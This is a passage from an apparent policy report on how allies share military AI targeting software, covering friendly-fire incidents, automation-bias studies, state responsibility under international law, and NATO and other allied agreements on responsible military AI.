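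Kuwait's part in the campaign is better documented. On the morning of 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian air and missile attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM announced the incident in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), adding that Kuwait had acknowledged it and thanking Kuwaiti forces for their support in the operation. People familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

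Early reports of the shootdown do not identify AI as a cause, and if a fighter pilot fired the missiles, the cause may lie in much older problems of identification and communication. The accident is a warning against attributing every coalition error in an AI-heavy campaign to AI. It also shows that the problem of telling friend from foe, which killed the Tornado's crew, remained unsolved.

### The reports about Lavender

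The best-known allegations of hasty human approval come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on software called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, although they knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

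Outsiders can't resolve that dispute, and the testimony comes from people whose names and records are not public. If the testimony is accurate, human approval became a formality. It reveals little about allies, because the officers described Israel's own system, rules and decisions.

### Experiments on trusting automated advice

Laboratory studies can separate the effect of software from other wartime problems. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid to alert them to events, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to give an alert, students who had it noticed 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without it. The instruments showed both groups everything they needed to notice these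 events, so the aid had made students worse at monitoring them.

The Minab investigators reportedly found the same kind of failure, in which staff relied on software to flag a problem and it did not. However, a student in a simulator is very different from a trained targeting team, and a 38-point gap in one task can't be assumed to hold in a headquarters. Teams may catch more errors than individuals, or each member may assume that someone else has checked.

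Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a larger and more international group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Australia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

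Given this pattern, allies that train thousands of staff quickly through short courses could bring sceptical officers only to the stage at which people trust the software too readily. This is speculation, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than following the same people through training. Their participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. The study is better evidence that trust varies with experience than that any particular army trusts AI too much.

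Neither experiment tested whether officers defer more to software when it comes from a trusted ally, which is the most important question for inherited practice. A researcher could test this cheaply by having officers from several countries judge the same targets with the same advice, some of it wrong, and changing only the label from "national system" to "partner's system". If officers accepted more of the bad advice under the partner's label, the alliance would be adding to their deference to the software.

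### Has one ally's AI caused another ally's error?

No public investigation has shown that one ally's AI practice caused another ally to make a mistake. The Tornado case is the closest, but Patriot was rule-based, and its American crew made the error. The 2015 Dutch strike on Hawija relied on a partner's intelligence but, as far as is publicly known, not on AI.

There may be no proven case because such errors are rare, because national vetoes and human checks stop them, or because they are hard to detect. NATO began to roll out MSS NATO only in May 2025, and its staff have used it mainly in exercises and daily work, not in a major war. Britain took almost 14 months to publish its findings on the Tornado, and CENTCOM took 20 months to publish those on the Navy jet. An investigator would also need to know which model and settings had produced a nomination, and allies often don't share those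 details.

Patriot had no proven case of this kind after the 1991 war. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but no aircraft was lost. The Army took this as a reason to trust the system more.

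## Who is responsible when a shared system contributes to a wrongful strike?

If investigators proved that one ally's software had led another to bomb the wrong building, victims could seek reparation from a state or the prosecution of an individual. Both depend on whether the strike broke the law, and even a strike that kills only civilians does not always do so.

In the earlier warehouse example, displaced families are living in the building. Ally A's model scores it as a missile store, and Ally B's aircraft destroys it.

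### When is a mistaken strike unlawful?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack. They must limit civilian harm, call off a mistaken attack, and do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. States generally read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

This is a duty to make an effort. An officer who made proper checks and honestly believed that the warehouse held missiles has probably not broken it, even though everyone inside was a civilian. Lawyers disagree about whether the state has still broken the separate rule against attacking civilians. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a strike like the one in Minab would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI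 output.

Whether B acted reasonably depends partly on when it could have asked questions. An officer with 90 seconds can't read a test report, but B's staff had months before the deployment to ask how often A's model is wrong in similar terrain. The best legal case against B may therefore be that its staff failed to ask this half a year earlier, though it is uncertain whether a court would look back that far.

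### When does helping make a state responsible?

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats several of them, including Article 16, as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. If State A's analysts and State B's pilots both contribute to a wrongful strike, each state is therefore responsible for what its own personnel did. Victims don't have to show that any official meant harm unless the rule that was breached requires intent.

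Under Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that assists another's wrongful act is responsible if it knows "the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and if the act would also be wrongful had the assisting state committed it. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend the act to happen and contribute significantly to it, though the help need not be essential. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, from a database of reparations cases, applies these conditions to European and other states that helped with American drone strikes.

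How much the helper must know or intend is disputed, and Moynihan (2016), writing for the think tank Chatham House, calls it a difficult issue. If A must want B to commit a wrongful act, allies will almost never be responsible, because they want their partners to hit lawful targets. If knowing what will happen is enough, A could become responsible by continuing to send nominations after learning that many of them were homes. Knowing only that its software sometimes makes mistakes would not be enough.

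The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, a proposal by academic lawyers, would also cover a helper that did not know of the wrongful act but should have. Under that test, A could not defend itself by saying it had never measured its model's errors. But states have not adopted the proposal as law.

Even when a helping state is responsible, it usually owes less than the state that carried out the act, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of Moynihan's paper. Article 47 instead covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, as A and B might be if they planned and flew the strike together. An injured state can then hold each of them responsible, though it can't recover more in total than it lost. B could not reduce its responsibility by blaming A. But if A's nomination and B's bombing are separate acts, Article 47 may not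 apply.

### One strike, worked in both directions

The table shows how these rules apply to the warehouse case and to a reversed case in which B supplies data to A's model and A carries out the strike.

| Legal question | A's model nominates, B strikes | B supplies data, A strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Whose strike is it? | B's | A's |
| Did the striking state do everything feasible to check? | Depends on what B could learn about A's model | Depends on how well A tested its own model and checked B's data |
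| Did the partner contribute significantly? | Probably, if the warehouse was on the list only because of A's model | Probably, if the nomination rested on B's data; less clearly if B's was one source among many |
| Did the partner know the circumstances? | Only if A knew who was inside, or perhaps knew that such nominations regularly hit homes | Only if B knew that its data was wrong and that A would strike because of it |
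| Would the strike be wrongful if the partner had done it? | Yes, if it broke a rule that also binds A | Yes, if it broke a rule that also binds B |

In the first case, B's officers believe that nine in ten of A's nominations are right, but only half are. A's testers know this and haven't told B. If B's belief was reasonable, B may have broken no rule. In that case, Article 16 can't apply to A, because a state can't be complicit in a lawful act.

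A could still have broken Article 57 itself. Its analysts developed the target, so they arguably helped to plan the attack. A would reply that it only passed on intelligence and left the decision to B. If that reply succeeds, no state will have legally wronged the families, even though one state knew how unreliable the nominations were and another dropped the bomb.

Suppose A had shared the figure and B had bombed the warehouse on the nomination alone. B's breach would be much easier to prove, and A would be closer to complicity if it knew that B was striking without further checks. Sharing error rates should prevent wrongful strikes, but it also creates evidence against both governments when one happens. Many lawyers would treat a deliberate decision not to ask as knowledge, but such a decision is hard to prove when allies don't normally ask.

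In the reversed case, a state is more often responsible. A owns the model, sets the confidence threshold and fires the weapon, so it can hardly claim not to have known an error rate it could have measured. B risks being held responsible mainly if it knew that its images were out of date and that A would use them for a strike. If B had tagged them "not for targeting" and A's staff overrode the tag, the tag would help to clear B and show that A had been warned.

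It can also be hard to say what a state knows. After the Minab strike, a lawyer could argue that the United States knew about changes at the school because one analyst had reportedly recorded them, or that it didn't know because nobody whose knowledge counted was aware of them.

### Must a state keep its allies within the law?

Under Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. Everyone accepts that this covers a state's own forces. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, extends the duty to people on the state's territory or under its jurisdiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that states must also use their influence to stop violations by partners. The United States rejected that wider reading in 2016 but said it promotes its partners' compliance as a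 matter of policy.

The dispute matters because the wider duty could apply where Article 16 does not. A would not need to know about a particular wrongful strike. If A saw that B's officers were approving A's nominations without checking them, it might have to warn B, train B's staff or stop sending nominations.

Such a duty can be difficult to enforce in court. In a case about Dutch support for Israel, the claimants wanted the Netherlands to end military cooperation as well as transfers of military goods, according to the Lieber Institute's *Dutch District Court Judgment on Military Support to and Trade with Israel* (2024). Völkerrechtsblog's *Dutch Court of Appeal Recognizes a Serious Risk of Genocide in Gaza* (2025) reports that in November 2025 an appeal court in The Hague confirmed that serious breaches of the law of war were taking place, but rejected every specific demand to halt exports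 and trade. The case shows that a court can agree with claimants about a partner's conduct and still refuse what they ask for, although it was not about shared targeting.

### What if NATO set the threshold?

According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the 2001 articles do not cover international organisations. The Commission completed separate articles for them in 2011. Under the 2011 articles, the conduct of forces that a state lends to an organisation counts as the organisation's own if the organisation has "effective control" over that conduct.

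A strike by a Dutch aircraft during a NATO mission would probably remain a Dutch act under this test, because the Netherlands keeps full command and its representative can veto the target. A confidence threshold chosen by staff at SHAPE is more plausibly NATO's own act. But NATO is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it generally has immunity in national courts. Victims would therefore have a better chance with a claim against the state that flew the aircraft, even if the mistake began with a setting at headquarters. Member states can also be responsible for helping an organisation commit a wrongful act, on conditions much like those in Article 16.

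### What does the commander answer for?

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their command or control, and to suppress and report them where necessary. Under Article 86, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and failed to take feasible steps against it.

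These articles suit a commander who learns that analysts are approving nominations without reading them and lets them continue. They are a poor fit for a faulty model, because software is not a subordinate and can't commit a breach, and the partner's engineers who chose the threshold are outside the B commander's authority. The author on The Cove writes that Australian commanders must exercise command responsibility for recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". Article 57, though, applies directly to the commander who decides to strike, whoever made the recommendation.

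A Pentagon official similarly told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This assigns the duty, but breaching it is not necessarily a crime. To prove a war crime, prosecutors usually have to show that the officer attacked civilians intentionally or, in some courts, recklessly. An officer who accepted a bad nomination in good faith has done neither. A country's military law may still punish negligence, but only by its own personnel.

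### Can a state rely on a partner's legal review?

A legal review should catch some of these problems before anyone uses the software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The protocol has more than 170 parties, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews.

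A state that buys a system can't simply adopt the conclusion of its partner's review. Britain, for example, does its own review even when another country's forces have already reviewed the equipment and are using it. A separate review makes sense because the buyer may have different legal obligations, or may combine the system with weapons the seller never considered. The buyer could still use the seller's file as evidence to avoid repeating every test.

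Buchan argues that software that helps choose targets needs a review even if a person makes the final decision. He counts it as a "means" of warfare, a category that includes equipment with a direct effect on a force's offensive capability. On this view, Israel's Lavender would need a review, but software that only maps terrain would not. Klonowska's *Article 36* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that decision support plays a critical part in the chain that leads to an attack. In a piece for the ICRC (2022), Klonowska adds that Article 36 has come to cover technologies that cause harm only indirectly.

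The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it would review decision support software only if it treated the software as an integral part of a weapon. An ally that only receives nominations from American software might argue that it has not acquired or adopted anything. If both positions hold, neither country's lawyers review the system that put the warehouse on the list.

Lawyers also disagree about when an updated weapon needs a new review. Damian Copeland and two colleagues favour reviewing AI-enabled weapons throughout their lives, and Australia's 2024 guide takes that approach for autonomous weapons. Buchan thinks that only a material change requires a new review. By that test, making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one, but modifying network-defence software so that it can attack an enemy's networks would.

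A retrained targeting model falls between these examples. Its function may stay the same while a given confidence score now reflects weaker evidence. A reviewer who looked only at function would see no change, even if the share of false detections had tripled. Such an increase should count as a material change, but someone has to test the update to discover it. On either view, therefore, every new version needs a test, even if few need a full legal review.

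Reviewers can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground, but badly at high speed on rough ground. A reviewer could tell commanders when to use it. In the warehouse case, A's lawyers might have required a second source for every nomination in a town. If B received only the nomination, its officers would not know about the condition.

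### Hawija: a partner's intelligence without AI

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s in an American-led coalition bombed a site in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group was making vehicle bombs. According to the official Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives at the site. A second explosion spread far beyond the target and killed at least 70 civilians. Dutch News' *Hawija victims say Dutch are liable for civilian deaths* (2023) puts the toll at 85 or more.

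The inquiry found that both the Dutch and the American military should have known that people lived in the industrial area around the site. The American commander knew that there was little intelligence and that homes were close by, and the inquiry concluded that he had knowingly taken a risk. Dutch personnel had acted carefully when they moved the strike from 21:00 to midnight. But the inquiry also called it a deliberate risk that the Netherlands had no military intelligence officer and no legal adviser at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, even though the United States had told it what staff to have there.

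The Dutch therefore had a veto but lacked the experts to question their partner's intelligence. In a 2025 debate, a member of parliament argued that attacking without enough information was itself unlawful (*Ongecorrigeerd stenogram*, an uncorrected transcript). The same argument could apply to an ally that never asks about a model's error rate.

Eleven claimants took the Dutch state to court over the Hawija bombing. In January 2024 the district court in The Hague ordered the state to support its claim that the military could not have known civilians would be hit, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. The order is important because it makes the state explain its ignorance instead of leaving the victims to disprove it. In *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the campaign group PAX took the order as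 a sign that the state could no longer shift responsibility to its allies, but an interim order for evidence does not settle that. The foundation still listed the case as ongoing in November 2025, more than ten years after the strike.

Some of the evidence was missing for most of that time. The defence ministry told the inquiry that footage from the morning after the strike had been overwritten. In March 2025 the ministry found the footage at an air base in Leeuwarden, and it showed destruction in the neighbouring residential areas. If a government can lose track of this footage, it can easily lose the record of which model version and threshold produced a nomination.

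### Mosul: lawful then, mistaken in hindsight

A lesser-known Dutch strike is even closer to the warehouse example. On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building at Mosul's university that the coalition had identified as part of an Islamic State headquarters. It was probably a residential building, and the strike killed seven civilians: two men, four women and a child. The Dutch defence staff's internal inquiry report, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), concluded that the target was legitimate on the information available at the time, though given what is known now, the building should never have been a target.

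The inquiry attributed the cause to the coalition's intelligence and blamed none of the Dutch personnel. It reasoned that a coalition depends on trust because no member can verify all the intelligence itself. The same reasoning is the best defence of an ally that relies on a partner's model, and it is a fair defence of the officer on duty.

The inquiry was more critical of what happened before the operation. The latest intelligence on the building was seven weeks old, within the coalition's agreed limit. The investigators thought the limit risky for a building that counted as military only because of how people were using it, since that use can change quickly. They wrote that the Netherlands should have considered this risk earlier, so that it could have set a caveat. A coalition's maximum age for intelligence is much like a confidence threshold, in that somebody sets it once and it then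 affects every target.

In 2017 the monitoring group Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to CENTCOM, which judged the report not credible and did not tell the Dutch. The Dutch began their inquiry only in 2023, after journalists investigated the strike. They sent CENTCOM new evidence, but in 2025 it kept to its judgement. In March 2026 the ministry apologised to the families and offered compensation, according to *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul* by the families' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. The families got an answer without a court finding that anyone had broken the law, but only after ten years and an investigation by journalists.

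Courts sometimes find a state liable. A Dutch court ruled that Dutch forces had unlawfully bombed a residential compound in Afghanistan in 2007, killing about 20 civilians, and ordered compensation for the victims (Quell, *Court rules Dutch state liable for 2007 Afghan bombing*). Lenneke Sprik, a Dutch security lecturer, told Courthouse News that such liability is uncommon.

### Does the law leave a gap?

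One view is that using a shared AI system takes no responsibility away from the people and states involved, because software can't bear legal responsibility. Somebody approved the warehouse as a target, somebody chose the threshold, and each worked for a state or an organisation that answers for its staff. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and under Article 47 it can't escape responsibility because other states share it. On this view, new rules about AI could do harm by suggesting that the existing ones don't apply.

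Oktenli takes the opposite view and fears that no one will be held accountable, because allies have not settled whose threshold applies. After a wrongful strike, the state that fired, the state that found the target and the commander could each blame the other two.

The first view is right about the duties, since everyone in the warehouse case has at least one under the law. Oktenli's worry is better founded when it comes to enforcing them. The families would need the nomination, the score, the threshold and the test results, which two governments would hold in secret files. They could sue B in B's courts, but A would normally have immunity there for the acts of its armed forces. If A is the United States, its own law bars damages claims arising from combat activities in wartime. The families' government would also find it hard to take A to the International Court of Justice, which won't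 rule on A's complicity if it must first judge B and B has not accepted its jurisdiction.

Better access to courts would not solve the problem of honest mistakes. Suppose a headquarters receives 200 target nominations, of which 10% are wrong, and its officers catch four out of five of the wrong ones. They will approve about four strikes on civilian buildings. Each may be a reasonable mistake by the officer who approved it, and so lawful. Yet anyone who knew the error rates could have predicted the approximate number of wrongful strikes before the first one.

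Mosul involved one bad piece of intelligence, but a model can produce such mistakes at a steady, measurable rate. It therefore makes more sense to examine the decision to use the model with that threshold than each approval. Article 57 could cover that decision if courts treat it as part of planning the attacks. If they do not, the law on attacks may not apply to the person with the most influence over how many civilian buildings the coalition hits.

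## What have allies agreed so far, and why not more?

Allies could deal with part of this problem by agreeing in advance who may set a shared threshold, what test results must support it, and whom staff must tell when it changes. None of their published agreements does this. The table lists the main arrangements, none of which creates a legal duty about how a force may use AI.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it asks | Who checks |
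|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | All NATO members and NATO's own bodies | Lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable AI, with steps against unintended bias | Each state for itself; NATO's project leaders assess their own projects |
| AUKUS work on autonomy | Australia, Britain, the United States | Joint trials and shared control software | The three governments |
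| AI Partnership for Defense (2020) | 13 countries at first, 16 by June 2021 | Exchange of practice on responsible AI | No outside body |
| Political Declaration (2023) | The United States, Britain, Canada, EU states, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and others | Lawful military AI that a state's own defence staff can audit | Each state for itself |
| REAIM declaration (2026) | 35 of the 85 countries at the summit | Political support for responsible military AI | No outside body |
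| Five Eyes guidance on AI agents (2026) | Cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States | Caution in giving software freedom to act | Each organisation that follows it |

### What NATO's principles commit allies to

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the six principles in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. In the published text, NATO and its members "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider deploying will follow the principles throughout its life. This promise is political, and the text states that the principles do not change existing national and international obligations. It also calls them a "baseline" for allies, some of which already had their own.

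Two of the six principles would help a great deal with inherited practice if allies applied them strictly. The reliability principle requires every AI application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them throughout its service. An ally could cite this to object when a headquarters moves a detector from desert to forest. The traceability principle calls for AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks at NATO or national level. On a strict reading, a target nomination would include the name and version of the model used to produce it. But "appropriately" lets each state decide how much its partners need to know. A check by the country that built the model also seems to satisfy the text, even if the country that drops the bomb never sees the result.

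Under the governability principle, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle doesn't specify who may do so when one country supplied the software, another relies on the output and NATO runs the server. NATO also promised to carry out risk or impact assessments before deploying AI, but the published text doesn't say whether member governments would receive them.

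The wording is probably this loose because targeting staff were not the only audience. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes NATO's published principles as informal codes that spread "soft norms", meaning expectations without legal force, and links them to the alliance's past difficulty in winning credibility with private companies. David van Weel, then a senior NATO official for new technology, was also worried about the public. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said people on discussion panels often told him they didn't trust military AI. A short list of values can reassure a sceptical audience or a start-up, but a targeting officer needs to know what error rate is acceptable.

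### A plan for shared testing

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO had not released the full document at the time, and its official summary contained few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). In the summary, NATO plans "key elements" of an alliance-wide TEVV landscape, which would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, a NATO agency that helps start-ups and other companies develop defence technology. These centres should be able to assess whether forces can use an AI application safely and in line with the six principles.

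The summary shows that this work was at an early stage. NATO still needed to learn which testers, laboratories and certification bodies existed and how mature they were, and it aimed only for a "baseline recommendation" of best practice. Its goals for adopting AI were firmer than its goals for using it responsibly. Allies were to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI through commitments in NATO's defence planning, while the tools for responsible use were to come in a "growing range", a goal vague enough that it is hard to tell when it has been missed.

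Allies have begun some joint testing. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an overview updated on 30 November 2026, records that a NATO range for uncrewed systems in Latvia launched its first test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) campaign in March 2026. The overview lists no similar campaign for decision support software. It also describes the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, endorsed by leaders in 2025, which gives allies a maximum of 24 months to adopt new products and integrate them into their forces. The plan also provides for NATO "standards of approval", so allies could in principle speed up adoption and introduce common checks at the same time.

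### The missing certification standard

NATO made its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board responsible for putting its principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, business or civil society. The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2023) expected the board to finish the standard by the end of that year.

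There is no public sign that the standard was finished. The November 2026 overview still lists the board, and the overview's timeline includes the meeting at which the work began, but no later entry announces a finished standard. NATO may have issued one internally or dropped the project without saying so. Almost three years after the deadline, companies and allied parliaments still have no publicly known standard to consult.

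NATO's description of the board calls for a "process standard", which would set out how a team should work but would not guarantee that its system performs well. A team could document its data, run the required tests and record the results, and still have a detector that raises too many false alarms, unless the process included a limit on them. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard "once issued". Meanwhile, leaders of NATO's AI projects are supposed to assess periodically whether their own work follows the principles. This self-assessment takes few resources and makes people read the principles, but the team that chose a threshold is badly placed to notice that it is too low.

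Everything the board produces is voluntary for member states. NATO also instructed the board not to create "unnecessary barriers" to fast adoption. This is an odd priority for a body with no power to stop a project, though it would be sensible for one that could delay projects with paperwork.

Work on responsible AI has produced at least one tool, the Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who build or manage AI projects. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said in autumn 2024 that his team had developed a version of it with NATO (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*). The American version is public, but the NATO version, which adapts it to the alliance's principles, is not. Because NATO helped write its version, allies that use it are not strictly inheriting American practice,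 but they do adopt many American ideas about what a careful review should cover. The Pentagon office that developed the toolkit has since lost staff.

### What the Ankara summit promised

At the July 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies committed to an interoperable warfighting cloud, which is shared computing and storage for military data, but they did not promise to make their AI models interoperable. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, the leaders wrote, "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." The word "interoperable" applies only to the cloud. ECFR describes a broader commitment, writing that the allies would develop drones, a warfighting cloud and AI models, and "pledged to make them interoperable".

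The declaration does not mention testing or responsible use. It is very short, and the 2024 strategy had already set a goal of "growing interoperability between all AI systems" in the alliance. Still, a common cloud could carry the output of one ally's model to all the others, and the leaders did not say what information about the model should accompany that output.

### Does NATO have a doctrine for AI?

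NATO does not appear to have published any operational doctrine specifically on AI. Britain's online collection of NATO doctrine, *Allied Joint Publications (AJPs)* (2013), lists no AI title among its recent additions up to April 2025. NATO's overview of November 2026 describes the alliance's AI strategies but no such doctrine. Neither source rules out a restricted text.

The closest substitute for shared doctrine is probably an AI handbook for military leaders from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre. It explains the limits and typical failures of decision support software, and the centre presents AI as a tool that should not replace human judgement. Officers can learn from it which questions to ask about a recommendation, but a handbook has no authority to establish whose answers are binding.

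NATO's general targeting doctrine still applies when software nominates a target, so the same people have to approve the strike. But the 2021 edition appeared more than three years before NATO bought Maven. A staff officer looking for which ally's confidence threshold governs a shared target list will have to check the orders for the particular operation, which may not include it.

### Agreements outside NATO

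AUKUS has gone furthest in practice. In February 2026 more than 200 people from the three countries took part in the latest Maritime Big Play exercise on Australia's east coast. They tested about thirty autonomous capabilities and carried out a live strike with a one-way attack munition, Global Security Review reports. The programme is also moving towards shared command-and-control software and a common technical baseline for the three navies' autonomous systems. Oktenli objects that the partners still lack a clear statement of when each country's machines may engage, one that other forces could rely on before an operation. If he is right, the number of allies can't be the only obstacle, because three countries that already share a great deal of intelligence should find such a statement much easier to write than NATO's 32 members would.

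In September 2020 the Pentagon convened the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum with members from inside and outside NATO, to promote responsible military AI and exchange good practice. By its fifth meeting, in March 2022, the forum had moved from general discussion to specific scenarios for using AI. An article in The National Interest argues that such American efforts are useful but focus too much on broad principles and technical matters such as data labels, when the ethics of a coalition strike depend on what commanders decide. Allies may also lack the vocabulary for a more detailed agreement. The article cites a 2021 study that counted 565 separate policy and ethics "risk elements" in the military use of autonomous systems, and suggests that partners start with a shared glossary.

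The Biden administration released its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It was meant to be more specific than the summit's statement. According to Grantland and colleagues, the declaration calls on states to obey international law and to develop AI with methods, data and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The word "their" gives the right to inspect a system to the state that owns it, but not to an ally that receives its target nominations.

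A state can stop following the declaration without breaking any law, so the declaration's influence depends on governments being willing to promote it. The United States has become less likely to do so. At the REAIM summit of February 2026, it declined to sign the closing document, "Pathways to Action", three years after using the same forum to launch its own declaration. China did not sign either. But 50 of the 85 countries present did not sign, so American policy explains only part of the weak support.

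The United States did join its closest intelligence partners in May 2026, when the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies published guidance on AI agents, programs that work through a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. According to Global Security Review, the agencies urged organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This is good advice for a headquarters, but it fits poorly with the Pentagon's January plan to develop agents for tasks that include executing the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The agencies also do not write rules of engagement, and their advice does not bind commanders.

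The UN weapons convention could turn a common position on autonomous weapons into treaty law. Its members planned a review conference for November 2026, after years of talks on the subject. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol. States that wanted a treaty could then negotiate one outside the convention, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Either way, the treaty would bind only the states that accept it and would probably not cover software that ranks targets for a human officer.

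### Secrecy and the rules on release

Major General Lynch, the NATO intelligence official who wants recipients to know which model produced a piece of intelligence, attributes much of the delay to paperwork. In May 2026 he said NATO needs new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and rules on what members may release to one another. He called this "unglamorous work", Military Times reported. He also said NATO knows how to do such work, since it has hundreds of agreed standards on subjects such as air defence and data formats. He expects the next few years to show whether it can do the same for AI before the technology overtakes it.

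Admiral Pierre Vandier, a French officer, leads NATO's military modernisation. On 25 November 2026 he told journalists in Brussels that NATO has the technology but cannot share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. Many AI systems depend on commercial clouds, and he called keeping secrets in one a major problem.

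Vandier believes AI can solve part of the problem. It could help allies' weapon systems communicate beyond what today's technical standards allow, and it could mask sensitive details so that a partner receives only what the operation requires. Both ideas could save much time, but they also create new ways for errors to go unnoticed. If one ally's system reports a "possible launcher" and the translating software passes it on as a "launcher", the recipient would act on a tentative identification as if it were certain. Masking could also remove the image or sensor details that would have given the recipient reason to doubt the report.

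NATO has at least agreed on a framework for sharing data and AI models. Under the data strategy that the North Atlantic Council approved in February 2025, NATO is building a system through which members can exchange both by 2030. Each country sets the rules for how others use the data it supplies. Governments probably wouldn't take part otherwise, but a country could follow every rule and still withhold the error rates its partners need.

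### Control over the use of force

Governments are also wary of promises about the use of force that they might regret in a crisis. The National Interest notes that coalition members often discover their disagreements only after fighting starts, and domestic politics often determines what each will contribute. A government that accepted a common authority threshold in peacetime might face voters who want a stricter one after the first civilian deaths, or commanders who want a looser one under heavy drone attack. It can change a national rule in a day, but changing a NATO rule would require the consent of all 32 members.

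Oktenli wants allies to publish standard declarations of what their autonomous systems may do and when a human must review an action. But an enemy could read a detailed public declaration to learn which members' machines hold fire, instead of having to probe the coalition. Allies could exchange the declarations in secret, but the exchange would then be subject to the same release rules that already slow their intelligence sharing.

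### Suppliers' secrets and American policy

A government can't promise its allies a record that its supplier won't provide. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe how this happens in the ordinary course of business. A company may explain its model only through its own documentation, leaving the military unable to work out why the model suppressed or changed an answer. It may also update the model and alter the kinds of errors it makes. Its ability to restrict or withdraw access gives it bargaining power, even if it never does so. Wei and Shu expect staff to adjust their expectations over time to fit the dominant supplier's product. This resembles inherited practice, except that the habits come from a company instead of an ally.

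Buyers can negotiate some of these terms, for example by insisting on the right to keep an older version. The United States is the largest buyer of most military AI and so has the most leverage, but its government currently has little interest in using it to build international rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complains that "too many" international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulation or cultural agendas at odds with American values, as Grantland and colleagues report. It wants allies to use American AI and adopt American export controls.

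The United States is refusing outside limits more than it is refusing to cooperate. Since the plan appeared, it has taken part in the AUKUS trials, the Five Eyes guidance and the Ankara declaration, none of which restricts how American forces may use AI. Other allies also gave up little in those arrangements. An agreement to exchange test results between the United States and its partners would require much more of all of them.

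### Could common standards deepen dependence?

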